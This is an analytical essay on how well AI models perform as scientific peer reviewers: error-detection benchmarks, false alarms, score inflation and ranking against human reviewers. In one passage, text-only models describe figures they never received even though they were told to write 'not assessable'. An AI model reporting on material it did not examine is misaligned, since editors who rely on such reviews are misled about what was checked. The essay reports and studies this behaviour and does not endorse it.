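Claude's mistaken criticism of the air-quality paper looked convincing. It quoted the manuscript, named a real bias and explained why the bias mattered. A judge who had only the review would have had good reason to rate it highly. As models get better at writing such criticisms, a judge's preference for them becomes weaker evidence that they are true.

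Checking claims against the manuscript, as King and Worthington did, should catch that kind of error. It would not catch the complaint about the CERN paper, because the statement about the manuscript was accurate, though the demand was unreasonable. This difference might explain why King and Worthington found fewer incorrect claims in the AI reviews than in the human ones, while the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study found the models less accurate than the best human reviewers. Other possible explanations are that Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any of those three models and that, under the matched condition, it had one manuscript to read instead of a folder of files.

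King and Worthington also did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice produced better papers. That would be a more useful test than anyone's preference, though a slow one. Planting errors is a quicker way to test one part of reviewing, and the newest models are very good at finding them. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in a medical test on which human reviewers had found 27% in 2008.

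### Two medical comparisons that disagree

Rajakumar, Sankaran, Ashok and a fourth co-author compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviews raised more detailed and more varied points of substance. *Just Ask the Model*, a 2026 study of AI research evaluation, adds that the AI reviews paid less attention to interpretation and originality. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

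In the cardiology study, by contrast, AI reviews scored higher than human ones. Zancanaro and colleagues took 40 manuscripts, half of which the journal had accepted, and compared their 77 human reviews with 41 reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. They do not give the model versions, but they used deep research mode, in which the models search the web and work for several minutes before answering. Two editors gave each review 0 to 2 points in each of seven areas. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The largest gaps were in precision (1.90 against 1.44) and balance (1.88 against 1.42). The paper's table shows significant differences in six areas, all except politeness, but its text counts only five.

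These two results may not conflict, because the studies measured different things. The cardiology editors scored each review on whether it was focused, balanced, specific, polite and clear in its recommendation. A competent report with few ideas of its own could get full marks. The AI reviews also averaged 13.2 out of 14, so even an outstanding human review could not have scored much higher. The *BMJ Open* comparison looked at the range and depth of the points, where a competent but conventional report does badly.

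A difference in models could also explain the split, especially if ChatGPT had no search tools in the *BMJ Open* study. But some evidence suggests that the criteria matter more. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with one simple prompt on submissions to the BMJ's journals. An experienced editor rated the reviews with a standard review-quality questionnaire and scored the models higher than the human reviewers for identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 against 2.70 out of 5) and for constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00). So even models that are now well out of date could beat human reviewers on this kind of scale. These preliminary results come from five submissions and one editor, so they can't settle whether the models or the criteria matter more.

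The choice of human reviews also matters. Zancanaro and colleagues kept all the historical reviews, good and bad, because editors receive both. This is a sensible comparison for an editor who wants to know what a model would add to the reports they usually get, but it is easier for the model than being compared with rapidPeer's hand-picked reviewers.

Zancanaro and colleagues mainly tested whether recommendations matched the journal's final decision. The AI's recommendation matched for 67.5% of manuscripts, and the human reviewers' majority recommendation matched for 71.9%. The researchers conclude that AI is "non-inferior", but the sample is too small to support this, because a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from the AI being 26 percentage points worse to 17 points better. Another problem is that all 41 AI reviews recommended major revision or rejection, and the comparison counted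 major revision as favourable.

The final decision is a doubtful standard for judging reviews. Yu (2026) questions its use in *At the heart of peer review*, and Matsubara (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, points out that decisions often depend on a journal's policy, timing and fit. A top-quartile journal accepted one of his own manuscripts after a lower-ranked journal had rejected it, with only minor formatting changes in between. The cardiology manuscripts partly support his point, since all 20 of the rejected ones have since been published. Using the decision as the standard also favoured the human reviewers, because the editors had read their reports before deciding.

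### Several AI reviews are not several independent opinions

Journals ask two or three people to review a paper partly because they notice different things. Kim and colleagues tested how far this holds for models by comparing every criticism with those of the paper's other reviewers, which gave 65,704 pairs. They counted two criticisms as similar if both were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 3% of pairs from two human reviewers were similar, compared with about 5% of pairs from a human and a model and 21% of pairs from two different models.

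GPT-5.4 did the comparing, after a trial on 164 pairs that people had labelled. In the trial it recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and wrongly marked 3.2% of the others as similar. Kim and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

true share = (observed share − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032)

If GPT-5.4 marked 6% of pairs as similar, the corrected share would be 3.3%, and about half of the marked pairs would be false positives. The small percentages therefore depend heavily on an error rate from a short trial, and the interval for human–AI pairs runs from 0.3% to 9.0%. The 21% figure for pairs of models is much more reliable, with an interval from 16% to 25%.

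A single AI reviewer adds correct criticisms to those of a human panel. About 26% of the models' criticisms matched nothing that any human reviewer had written. The scientists judged 81.8% of these to be correct, close to the 84.4% for criticisms that humans had also made. Among the correct criticisms, 57.6% of those made only by models had the highest importance, against 63.5% of those that humans had also made. One model also raised 27% of the criticisms on a human reviewer's list, about the same as a second human did (26%).

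Adding more models helps less than it would if their criticisms were independent. If three reviewers each had an independent 27% chance of making a given human criticism, at least one of them would make it 61% of the time, but at least one of the three models made it 46% of the time. Some of this shortfall would occur with human reviewers too, because some faults are easier to see than others. The three models commented on 83% of the parts of the paper that the human reviewers had criticised, but often made a different complaint.

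The overlap matters most when the models are wrong. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 15% chance of objecting to a procedure that is normal in the field. If their mistakes are independent, all three will object 0.3% of the time, and an editor who sees three objections can be fairly confident that there is a real problem. If the objections all come from the same gap in knowledge about the field's conventions, all three can object up to 15% of the time, and the second and third objections add no information. Models trained on much the same text probably share some of these gaps. Kim and colleagues also gave all three models the same prompt, which probably increased the overlap, so different prompts might reduce it.

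Editors can face this problem without asking for AI reviews. In Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, an editor describes receiving two reports on a paper. Both dwelt on its ethical contribution, to which the author had already given a full paragraph, and both asked for more econometric checks, though the paper had plenty. The econometric requests were odd because the reviewers had a theoretical background. The editor suspected that both had used AI to write large parts of their reports, and was unsure whether to reject the paper because of them, ignore them or look for new reviewers.

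## Checking whether the reviewer finds errors

Experts often disagree about whether a criticism matters. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of scientists disagreed roughly 40% of the time. Experts have much less to disagree about when someone has put a known error into the paper, because a reviewer who overlooks it has missed a real mistake, whatever other reviewers thought of the paper. Seeded errors can also show that a model does better than people. Measures such as recall in PeerReview Bench can't show this, because they count only the model's criticisms that people also made.

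In an early use of this test, *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer science papers with one deliberate error each, and GPT-4 found 7 of the errors. More recent tests use full-length papers, and one includes more than a thousand errors.

### How to run the test

The errors have to be hard enough to separate good reviewers from bad ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers after discarding a first set that was too easy for the models. Litvak made harder errors by deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors, graded subtle, clear or blatant, into 30 preprints on astrophysics and machine learning. One subtle numerical error changes 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract, a clear one changes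 about 290,000 galaxies to 29,000, and a blatant one gives percentages that add up to 115%. The team chose preprints newer than the models' training data so that no model could have memorized the originals.

Someone then has to check that each edit made the paper wrong and that a reader could tell from the manuscript. Alharbi made sure that every edited paper still contained the evidence against the new statement. Zubeldia and colleagues relied on a weaker, automatic check that the edit had changed the right passage and that the file still compiled. Their mildest errors include typos such as "affect" for "effect", which a sensible referee might leave out of a report, so missing one is only weak evidence of a poor reviewer.

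The reviewer should get the paper with the prompt it would get in normal use, without a hint that anything is wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues show how much the prompt can matter. Their short prompt asked for a referee report in one sentence, while the long one gave 978 lines of instructions on what to check. These are the shares of planted errors that each system found:

| System | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
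|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only read the astrophysics manuscripts and replied when it had the short prompt, but wrote and ran Python scripts to check the numbers when it had the long one. A user who asks for "a referee report" may therefore get less than half of what the system can do.

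A detection should count only if the review itself identifies the right place and the right problem. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a small specialised model that found 27% of 115 inserted logical errors. Some of its misses were errors it had noted in its working log but left out of the final report. Other models usually judge whether each error was found, which works fairly well when they have a record of what changed. For one paper by Zubeldia and co-authors, one of them rechecked 132 of these decisions without seeing the models' verdicts and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had given the review too much credit.

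The same reviewer also has to read sound papers, because a reviewer that objects to everything will find every planted error. Many studies skip this step. Neither Litvak nor Alharbi counted false alarms.

### Errors in text and errors in figures

Alharbi put errors into 55 of the 165 conference submissions and varied whether the models saw the figures, which affiliations the authors had, and whether the prompt asked for cross-checking. Both models reviewed each paper three times under every condition that applied to it, which produced 9,900 reviews.

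The overall detection rate was 12.1%, but rates varied widely by type of error. Given only the text, Pixtral Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with p = 0.08, and 36% of the numerical contradictions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B found 28% and 1%, respectively. Neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

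Giving the models the figures made them worse at finding errors. Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen's detection rate fell from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14%. The scores they gave also rose, by 0.5 to 0.9 points for Qwen and 0.1 to 0.2 for Pixtral. Neither model reliably checked any of the visual errors against the relevant figure.

Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the models had not received, even though the review form told them to write "not assessable". Alharbi gives this proportion in the abstract but doesn't explain how to tell a description of a figure from a paraphrase of the text about it, so the exact number may not mean much. Such descriptions can still mislead, because an editor who reads a comment on a figure will assume that the reviewer looked at it.

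As with the scores, affiliations made no clear difference to error detection. The odds of finding an error were 1.09 times as high with prestigious affiliations as with none, and 1.04 times as high with obscure ones, and both differences could easily be chance. But Alharbi invented the obscure institutions, so the models may have treated them as unfamiliar rather than low in status. Alharbi also had Qwen act as editor, given the paper and two reviews. Its decisions matched the conference's in 60.6% of cases, exactly the same rate as accepting every paper with an average score of at least 6. Since average scores were between 7 and 8, that rule probably accepts nearly every paper.

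These results are a reason to be careful about figures and about statements in reviews about what was looked at, but I wouldn't use them to estimate how many errors a current model misses. Pixtral Large also judged which errors the reviews had found, including its own reviews, though Alharbi agreed with 92.1% of 63 sampled verdicts. GPT-5.5 found about five times the share of errors with a one-sentence prompt, but in different papers. Even GPT-5.5 is no longer new, and Claude Opus 5.5 found nearly all the errors in GeekWeek's medical test.

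### Contradictions near the main claim

An error in the main result matters more than one in a minor setting, but a single detection rate gives both the same weight. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) try to measure the difference in *Beyond Imitation*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each of 257 papers from five AI conferences into a network of claims, evidence, methods and implementation details, with links between points that support each other. A main claim has distance 0, a point directly linked to it has distance 1, and so on. For each distance in a paper, they made a copy with one contradiction at that distance, which gave 1,164 copies.

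They also built a reviewer that reads the paper in three passes. Claude Sonnet 4 first writes an outline of the main ideas. It then rereads the paper with the outline as a guide, adds the evidence for each point, and notes weaknesses and doubtful assumptions. It writes the review only in the third pass. The idea is that a model is more likely to notice a contradiction once it has worked out what the paper argues.

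This layered review found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best of three earlier review systems. All the systems generally did worse as the distance grew, which suggests that the distances capture something about importance. Part of the advantage comes from the model. The earlier systems ran on versions of GPT, and one of them improved considerably when Teo and colleagues switched it to Claude Sonnet 4 and let it read the whole paper, though the layered review remained well ahead. They also report that a single prompt containing all three steps performed comparably at about a third of the cost. If that holds for finding contradictions too, the instructions matter more than the separate readings.

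The 70% figure also comes from four reviews of each paper, and a contradiction counted as found if any of the four mentioned it. If the reviews were independent, a 26% chance of noticing a contradiction in each review would be enough to reach 70%. The real single-review rate is probably higher, because repeated runs of one model tend to notice the same things. Averaged over all distances, a single layered review still beat the earlier systems by more than 20 percentage points. Teo and colleagues designed both the reviewer and the test, so it would be good for somebody else to repeat the comparison.

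Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found that the repeats added nothing, but combining different models caught more errors. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 psychology errors and Claude Opus 4.8 found 52, while all the general-purpose models together found 91. Adding two commercial review tools raised the total to 93.

### Real errors in withdrawn papers

Planted errors may not resemble the ones researchers make, so the alternative is to collect papers whose authors have admitted a mistake. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, started with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because of critical errors. They used a model to discard papers whose withdrawal notice didn't specify the error, which left 2,190. They then checked these by hand and removed duplicates, papers that weren't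 in English, and papers whose errors nobody could detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code. This left 1,225 papers, and they tested five models on a random 245, about half of them in mathematics.

Each model could report up to five critical problems. The models had no web access, because a search might have turned up the withdrawal notice. When they received PDF files, o3 found the admitted error in 48.2% of the papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 11.0%. Claude reported no problems in about two thirds of the papers. It found the admitted error in 24.1% when it received the LaTeX source (the code used to typeset a paper), so it probably missed some errors because it couldn't read the PDFs properly.

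The choice of judge changed these numbers a great deal. Zhang and Abernethy counted an error as found only if Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both judged that the model had described the same problem as the authors. o3's rate would have been 80.4% with Gemini as the only judge and 50.2% with o3 as the only judge. Gemini's matches sometimes relied on guesses, such as that an unnumbered equation was "extremely likely" to be the equation 13 in the notice.

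These models are now old, and newer ones do better on at least one kind of error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors from 83 papers, each acknowledged by the paper's authors. The best model, again o3, found 21.1% of them in an average run. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 of these errors, all in equations or proofs, and the model found 55.2%. Google's own tool, which splits a paper into sections and uses more computation on the harder ones, found 89.7%.

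The rise from 21.1% to 55.2% overstates the progress. Proof errors were already o3's best category. It found 62.6% of them in at least one of four attempts, but none of the duplicated figures. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader than the original, one that accepted equivalent descriptions of an error. Google's tool uses web search to check its findings, and they don't mention blocking withdrawal notices in the test. Still, 26 of 29 is a striking result, and the tool constructed a counterexample to a false claim about Banach spaces that the plain model had accepted.

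Google also offered an earlier version of the tool to authors before they submitted to two conferences. Of the 733 authors who answered the survey at ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35.4% said that the tool had found a significant gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, 11.6% of 124 respondents said so. People the tool had helped may have been more likely to respond. But these were natural errors in unpublished work, so no model could have looked them up.

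### Why inserted errors are often easier to find

Teo and colleagues also tested their layered reviewer on Zhang and Abernethy's withdrawn papers. The reviewer found 16% of the errors when the judge required an exact match with the withdrawal notice, and 26% when the judge accepted a similar concern. Both rates are far below the 70% it reached on planted contradictions in main claims.

Inserted errors are probably easier to find mainly because the truth usually remains elsewhere in the paper, so the reviewer can catch the changed sentence by comparing it with another. An author who believes a false lemma builds the rest of the argument on it, so the paper is internally consistent and the reviewer has to redo the mathematics. Inserted text can also read oddly. People who examined 50 of the contradictions inserted by Teo and colleagues thought that 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences,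 though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

Other differences exaggerate the gap. The withdrawn papers are mostly in mathematics and physics, while Teo and colleagues designed their reviewer for machine learning. Withdrawal notices can also be too vague to match with a review's criticisms. In one case, the notice mentioned only "a flaw in Lemma 9". The review had questioned whether Lemmas 7 and 9 were correct, but the judge did not count this as an exact match.

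The inserted errors that are very hard to find tend to contradict nothing in the manuscript. Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Misquoted sources are hard to detect for a similar reason. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 79.5% of Zubeldia and colleagues' numerical errors in astrophysics but only 18.2% of the citation errors. Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, always downloads them and found 46.7% of the citation errors. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 found 57.8% of the citation errors without downloading anything, probably because it had learned more of that literature in training.

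Careful insertion can also make errors in the main claims hard to find. *FLAWS* (2025) inserted 713 errors that undermined key claims and tried to avoid wording that would give them away. GPT-5's ten best guesses included the right passage only 39.1% of the time. o3 had a higher rate on withdrawn papers with five guesses, but the papers and scoring rules differ too much for a direct comparison. Collections of natural errors have their own selection problem because they can't include mistakes that nobody has noticed.

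### What false alarms do to a detection rate

Suppose that 20 of 100 papers contain a serious error, and that an AI reviewer flags 60% of the flawed papers and 30% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The reviewer flags 36 papers, 12 of them correctly. Its recall is 60%, but its precision is 33%. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would reject two sound papers for each flawed one and let eight flawed papers through. The flags are still informative, since a flag raises the chance of a serious error from 20% to 33% and the absence of one lowers it to 12.5%. A flag adds ln(0.60/0.30), or 0.69, to the log-odds of a serious error, whatever the starting probability.

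If only 5 papers in 100 had a serious error, fewer than 10% of the same reviewer's alarms would be correct. In the original example, finding 90% of the errors instead of 60% would raise precision from 33% to only 43%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 30% to 10% would raise it to 60%.

Some models report errors in nearly every article. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked open-weight models whether published articles contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B for over 90% in six of eight journals. Some of these articles surely contain errors, but a model that nearly always answers yes can't help an editor choose which ones to check.

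Zubeldia and colleagues report much lower false-positive rates for newer systems, below 10% for most of them, but they measure the share of flags that were false rather than the share of sound papers that received a false flag. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 69 flags on the 15 unedited machine-learning papers, and the judges rejected 9 of them, or 13%. Those nine flags could have fallen on as many as nine of the 15 papers, which would mean a false-alarm rate of 60% for an editor who rejects any flagged paper.

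The opposite problem affects the 6.1% precision that Son and colleagues report for o3, because they counted every flag that didn't match an acknowledged error as false. Under this rule, a model that reports five problems in a paper with one acknowledged error can't exceed 20%, even if the other four problems are real. Zhang and Abernethy instead had models judge each reported problem, and both judges accepted an average of 29.5% of those o3 reported. Authors who tried Teo and colleagues' system agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses they rated (68%), even though authors have a motive to reject criticism.

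Extra comments also take time to read. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on the ten papers to find 71 errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 227 to find 52. The eleven systems on the leaderboard together wrote 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, and others may describe real faults in the original papers. Someone would have to sort through them all to benefit from the pooled detection rate.

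False alarms are harder to count than detections because nobody has a list of everything wrong with a real paper. Zubeldia and colleagues' judges correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 when deciding whether a review had found a planted error, but only at 0.32 to 0.58 when deciding whether a general criticism of an unedited paper was false. For mathematical criticisms, the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module as the judge, which could favour Skepthical. Based on that module's judgments, 30% of the frontier systems' mathematical criticisms were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an editor should have somebody work through the algebra before sending such a criticism to the authors.

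## Reading the scores an AI reviewer gives

To turn a list of errors into a score, a reviewer has to decide how much each error matters and how the paper compares with others. The score is the easiest part of a review to misuse, because a conference can sort thousands of papers by score without anybody reading the reviews.

### Three faults that can occur separately

Scores can be too high on average, which is score inflation. They can cover too narrow a range, so that weak and strong papers get almost the same number. Or they can put the papers in the wrong order. Suppose that five papers deserve 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points out of 10, and that three AI reviewers score them like this:

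| Paper | Deserved score | "Too high" | "Too narrow" | "Wrong order" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| E | 9 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three reviewers average 6, so an editor might subtract one point from every score. This completely corrects the "too high" reviewer. The "too narrow" reviewer's scores become 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which are still two points too high for paper A and two points too low for paper E. The editor could fix this by doubling each score's distance from the average, but only because the reviewer gave every paper a different score. If A and B had received the same score, no arithmetic could separate them. Neither adjustment corrects the "wrong order" reviewer. Subtracting a point leaves B at the top and D at the bottom, and only reduces the average error from 3.4 points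 to 3.2.

An AI reviewer's scores for real papers have to be compared with those of human reviewers, who often disagree. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found that across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, one reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the papers in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

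### Older open-weight models gave nearly everything a high score

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on papers with public human reviews. With the full text, the models gave average scores of 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, while human reviewers gave most papers between 3 and 7.

Two figures in the paper's abstract should be read with some care. The first is that the models overestimated scores by 3 to 5 points. With full texts, the average size of the error ranged from 2.1 points (GPT-OSS-120B) to 3.4 points (Llama 3.3 70B). A model's average overestimate can't be larger than its average error, so no model given full texts overestimated by more than 3.4 points on average. The second figure is a correlation of 0.15 with human reviewers. That matches the best result in a separate test that gave five models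 only the title, keywords and abstract, where Gemma 3 27B reached 0.153 and Llama 3.3 70B only 0.001. The 0.15 figure is therefore a poor guide to how well such models rank papers they are given in full.

The models' scores were off by an average of about 4.5 to 6.2 points for papers that human reviewers had rated 3 or lower, but by only 0.6 to 1.0 points for papers rated 7 or higher. Akella and colleagues conclude that the models do a decent job on strong papers. But a reviewer that gave every paper an 8 would produce much the same pattern, so accuracy on strong papers is no evidence that a model can recognise them.

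The models also rated their own confidence, and nearly always put it between 70% and 100% when they had the full text, whether their score was close to the human one or far above it. With only the abstract, they were sometimes less sure. Reading the whole paper thus made them more confident without making them much more accurate. (This is confidence in a rating, which is a different scale from the probability that a claim is true.)

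Better instructions can reduce the inflation. When Akella and colleagues explained the scoring scale more carefully and let two of the models reason for longer, the average error fell from 1.9 points to 1.1 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2.8 to 1.8 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear which one helped, and they report that alignment with human judgements did not improve. Guo cites a clearer case by Qin and colleagues, who gave a model the guidance that conferences write for senior reviewers. The average gap to human scores shrank from 1.46 points to 0.20, while the rank correlation only rose from 0.377 to 0.387. The guidance lowered the scores, much as subtracting a constant would, but barely changed how the model ranked the papers.

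### Which newer models are stricter

By 2026, score inflation depended more on who made the model than on how new it was. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than human reviewers' scores, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 scored the two sets of ICLR papers about half a point lower than human reviewers did.

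The paper's counts also show how often each model gave at least an 8, which means "accept, good paper" on ICLR's scale. On ICLR 2025, Llama 3.3 70B did so for 97% of the papers, Claude Haiku 4.5 for about 20%, GPT-5.4 for 4% and GPT-5.4-mini for none. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest of the twelve models, did so for 86%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash a year earlier.

A model can have a low average score without being strict with weak papers. Three quarters of the ICLR 2025 sample were accepted papers, and half were orals and spotlights, the conference's top categories. A model that gave every paper a 6 would underrate many of these, so its average could be lower than the human average even if it scored every rejected paper too high.

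It helps, then, to look at weak and strong papers separately. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, took 300 ICLR 2026 submissions on similar topics. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third accepted as orals. Each model reviewed every paper once, with the same instructions and no web search. These are the median scores, on a scale from 0 to 10:

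| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers and posters scores that did not differ significantly from human scores, and they scored orals lower than humans did. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored about two points too high throughout. Subtracting two points would give it the same medians as the other two models, which shows that how high a model scores overall is a poor guide to the rest of its judgement.

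All three models gave higher scores to accepted papers than to rejected ones. The published test statistics seem to come from 150 of the papers rather than all 300. If so, a random accepted paper scored higher than a random rejected one 79% of the time with GPT-5.4, 75% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 69% with Gemini, counting ties as half. For human reviewers it was 92%, but their scores had influenced the decisions.

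None of the models gave significantly different scores to posters and orals, though the human reviewers clearly did. Human scores help determine which papers become orals, so this is weak evidence that the models can't recognise outstanding work, but it does show that nobody could use these scores to choose the orals.

### Strictness can change with the next version

Guo tested the same question on twenty models released in 2026, up to GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The papers were ICLR 2027 submissions that had not yet been decided, so the outcomes were not available to any model. Reviewers at that conference score papers 1 (clear rejection), 2 (weak rejection), 3 (weak acceptance) or 4 (clear acceptance). The table shows results for eleven of the models on a sample of 24 papers. Each model gave every paper a percentile from 0 to 100 for its place among all submissions,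 and the last column gives the rank correlation between these percentiles and the average human scores.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Papers rated 3 or 4 | Correlation with human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 82% | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 54% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 17% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 12% | 0.43 |
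| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 79% | 0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | 8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 17% | 0.31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | 29% | 0.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 4% | 0.44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | 4% | 0.24 |
| Human reviewers | | 31% | |

Within eight months, Claude went from being much more generous than human reviewers to being much stricter. Its ranking of the papers hardly improved, and with so few papers, the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. A larger random sample of 183 submissions confirmed the change in strictness. Claude Opus 4.6 put 62% on the accept side and Opus 5.5 put only 10% there, and no paper moved up.

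A model that matches human scores at one conference may not match them at the next. Claude Opus 4.6 had looked well calibrated on the ICLR 2026 papers but accepted 82% of the ICLR 2027 papers, partly because the papers themselves differed. Guo's study also used its own prompt to have Opus 4.6 review some ICLR 2026 submissions, and the model accepted 28% of those it did not claim to recognise. All five models that reviewed both sets placed the ICLR 2027 papers higher, by 9 to 20 percentile points. Opus 4.6 switched from a 2 to a 3 at about its own 42nd percentile, so a moderate shift was enough to raise many papers to a 3.

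Telling the model how many papers to accept doesn't reliably help either. When the models were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted and were asked to score accordingly, Opus 5.5's acceptance rate stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6's rose to 92%.

Guo investigated where the change came from by removing every score and recommendation from the reviews and having each version rate the other's criticisms without seeing the paper. Replacing Opus 4.6's criticisms with those of Opus 5.5 lowered the share of accepted papers by an average of 35 percentage points across the two raters. Harsher language accounted for some of this drop, which shrank to 24 points after another model rewrote all the criticisms in neutral words.

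The main remaining difference may be thoroughness. In the neutral versions, Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses listed for 30 of the papers and judged that the text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. If that is right, Opus 5.5 scores papers lower largely because it finds more real faults. Human reviewers don't list 27 faults per paper, so their scores aren't comparable with scores based on such a list. A conference that switched to Opus 5.5 but kept a cut-off set for Opus 4.6 would reject many more papers, even though the papers were no worse.

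### Why the range is still too narrow

Score inflation has eased, but the range of scores is still narrow. The twenty models in Guo's study gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers gave the lowest or highest score in 12 of 72. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each gave 23 of the 24 papers a 2. They did little better with papers that had won awards at major conferences. Astra gave a 1 or a 2 to 18 of the 20 award winners it did not recognise, and its median percentile for those 20 was 59, against 58 for ordinary submissions. Gemini 4 Argon separated the two groups much better, with a median of 77 for award winners and 58 for ordinary submissions.

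A narrow range of ratings can hide a useful ranking. On ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, Astra's ratings scored 0.51 at telling accepted papers from rejected ones, where 0.5 is chance. Its percentiles for the same papers scored 0.72. So the model could partly distinguish better papers from worse ones, but its ratings didn't show this because almost all of them were 2.

When Guo converted the percentiles to four levels, in the same proportions as human reviewers use them, the results agreed with human reviewers about as well as the percentiles had. The fault is therefore not that the scale has only four points. Anyone ranking papers should ask the model for a percentile, or for a comparison with other papers, and convert the answer to a score afterwards.

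Percentiles also make two versions of a model easier to compare. When each version of Opus accepted the top 30% of papers by its own percentiles, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers. With the ordinary ratings they agreed on 32, which is about what chance would give. But accepting papers by percentile did not noticeably improve agreement with the human reviewers. As in the invented example, rescaling can correct the level and range of the scores but does not change the order of the papers.

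### How good is the ranking?

The most useful way to judge how well a model ranks papers is to compare it with one more human reviewer. For each of up to 119 papers, Guo set aside one of the three human reviewers and checked whether that reviewer or the model agreed better with the other two. Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the other two reviewers, compared with 0.23 for the human. On a slightly larger set of papers, GPT-6 Astra reached 0.32 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.31, compared with 0.14 for the human.

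The models were ahead in all three comparisons, but the 95% interval for each lead just includes zero. Some of the human reviewers may have used AI, which would make the models look better than they are. Current models seem to rank machine-learning papers about as well as one human reviewer, which isn't very well. Guo has registered further tests against the conference's decisions, due on 16 December 2026.

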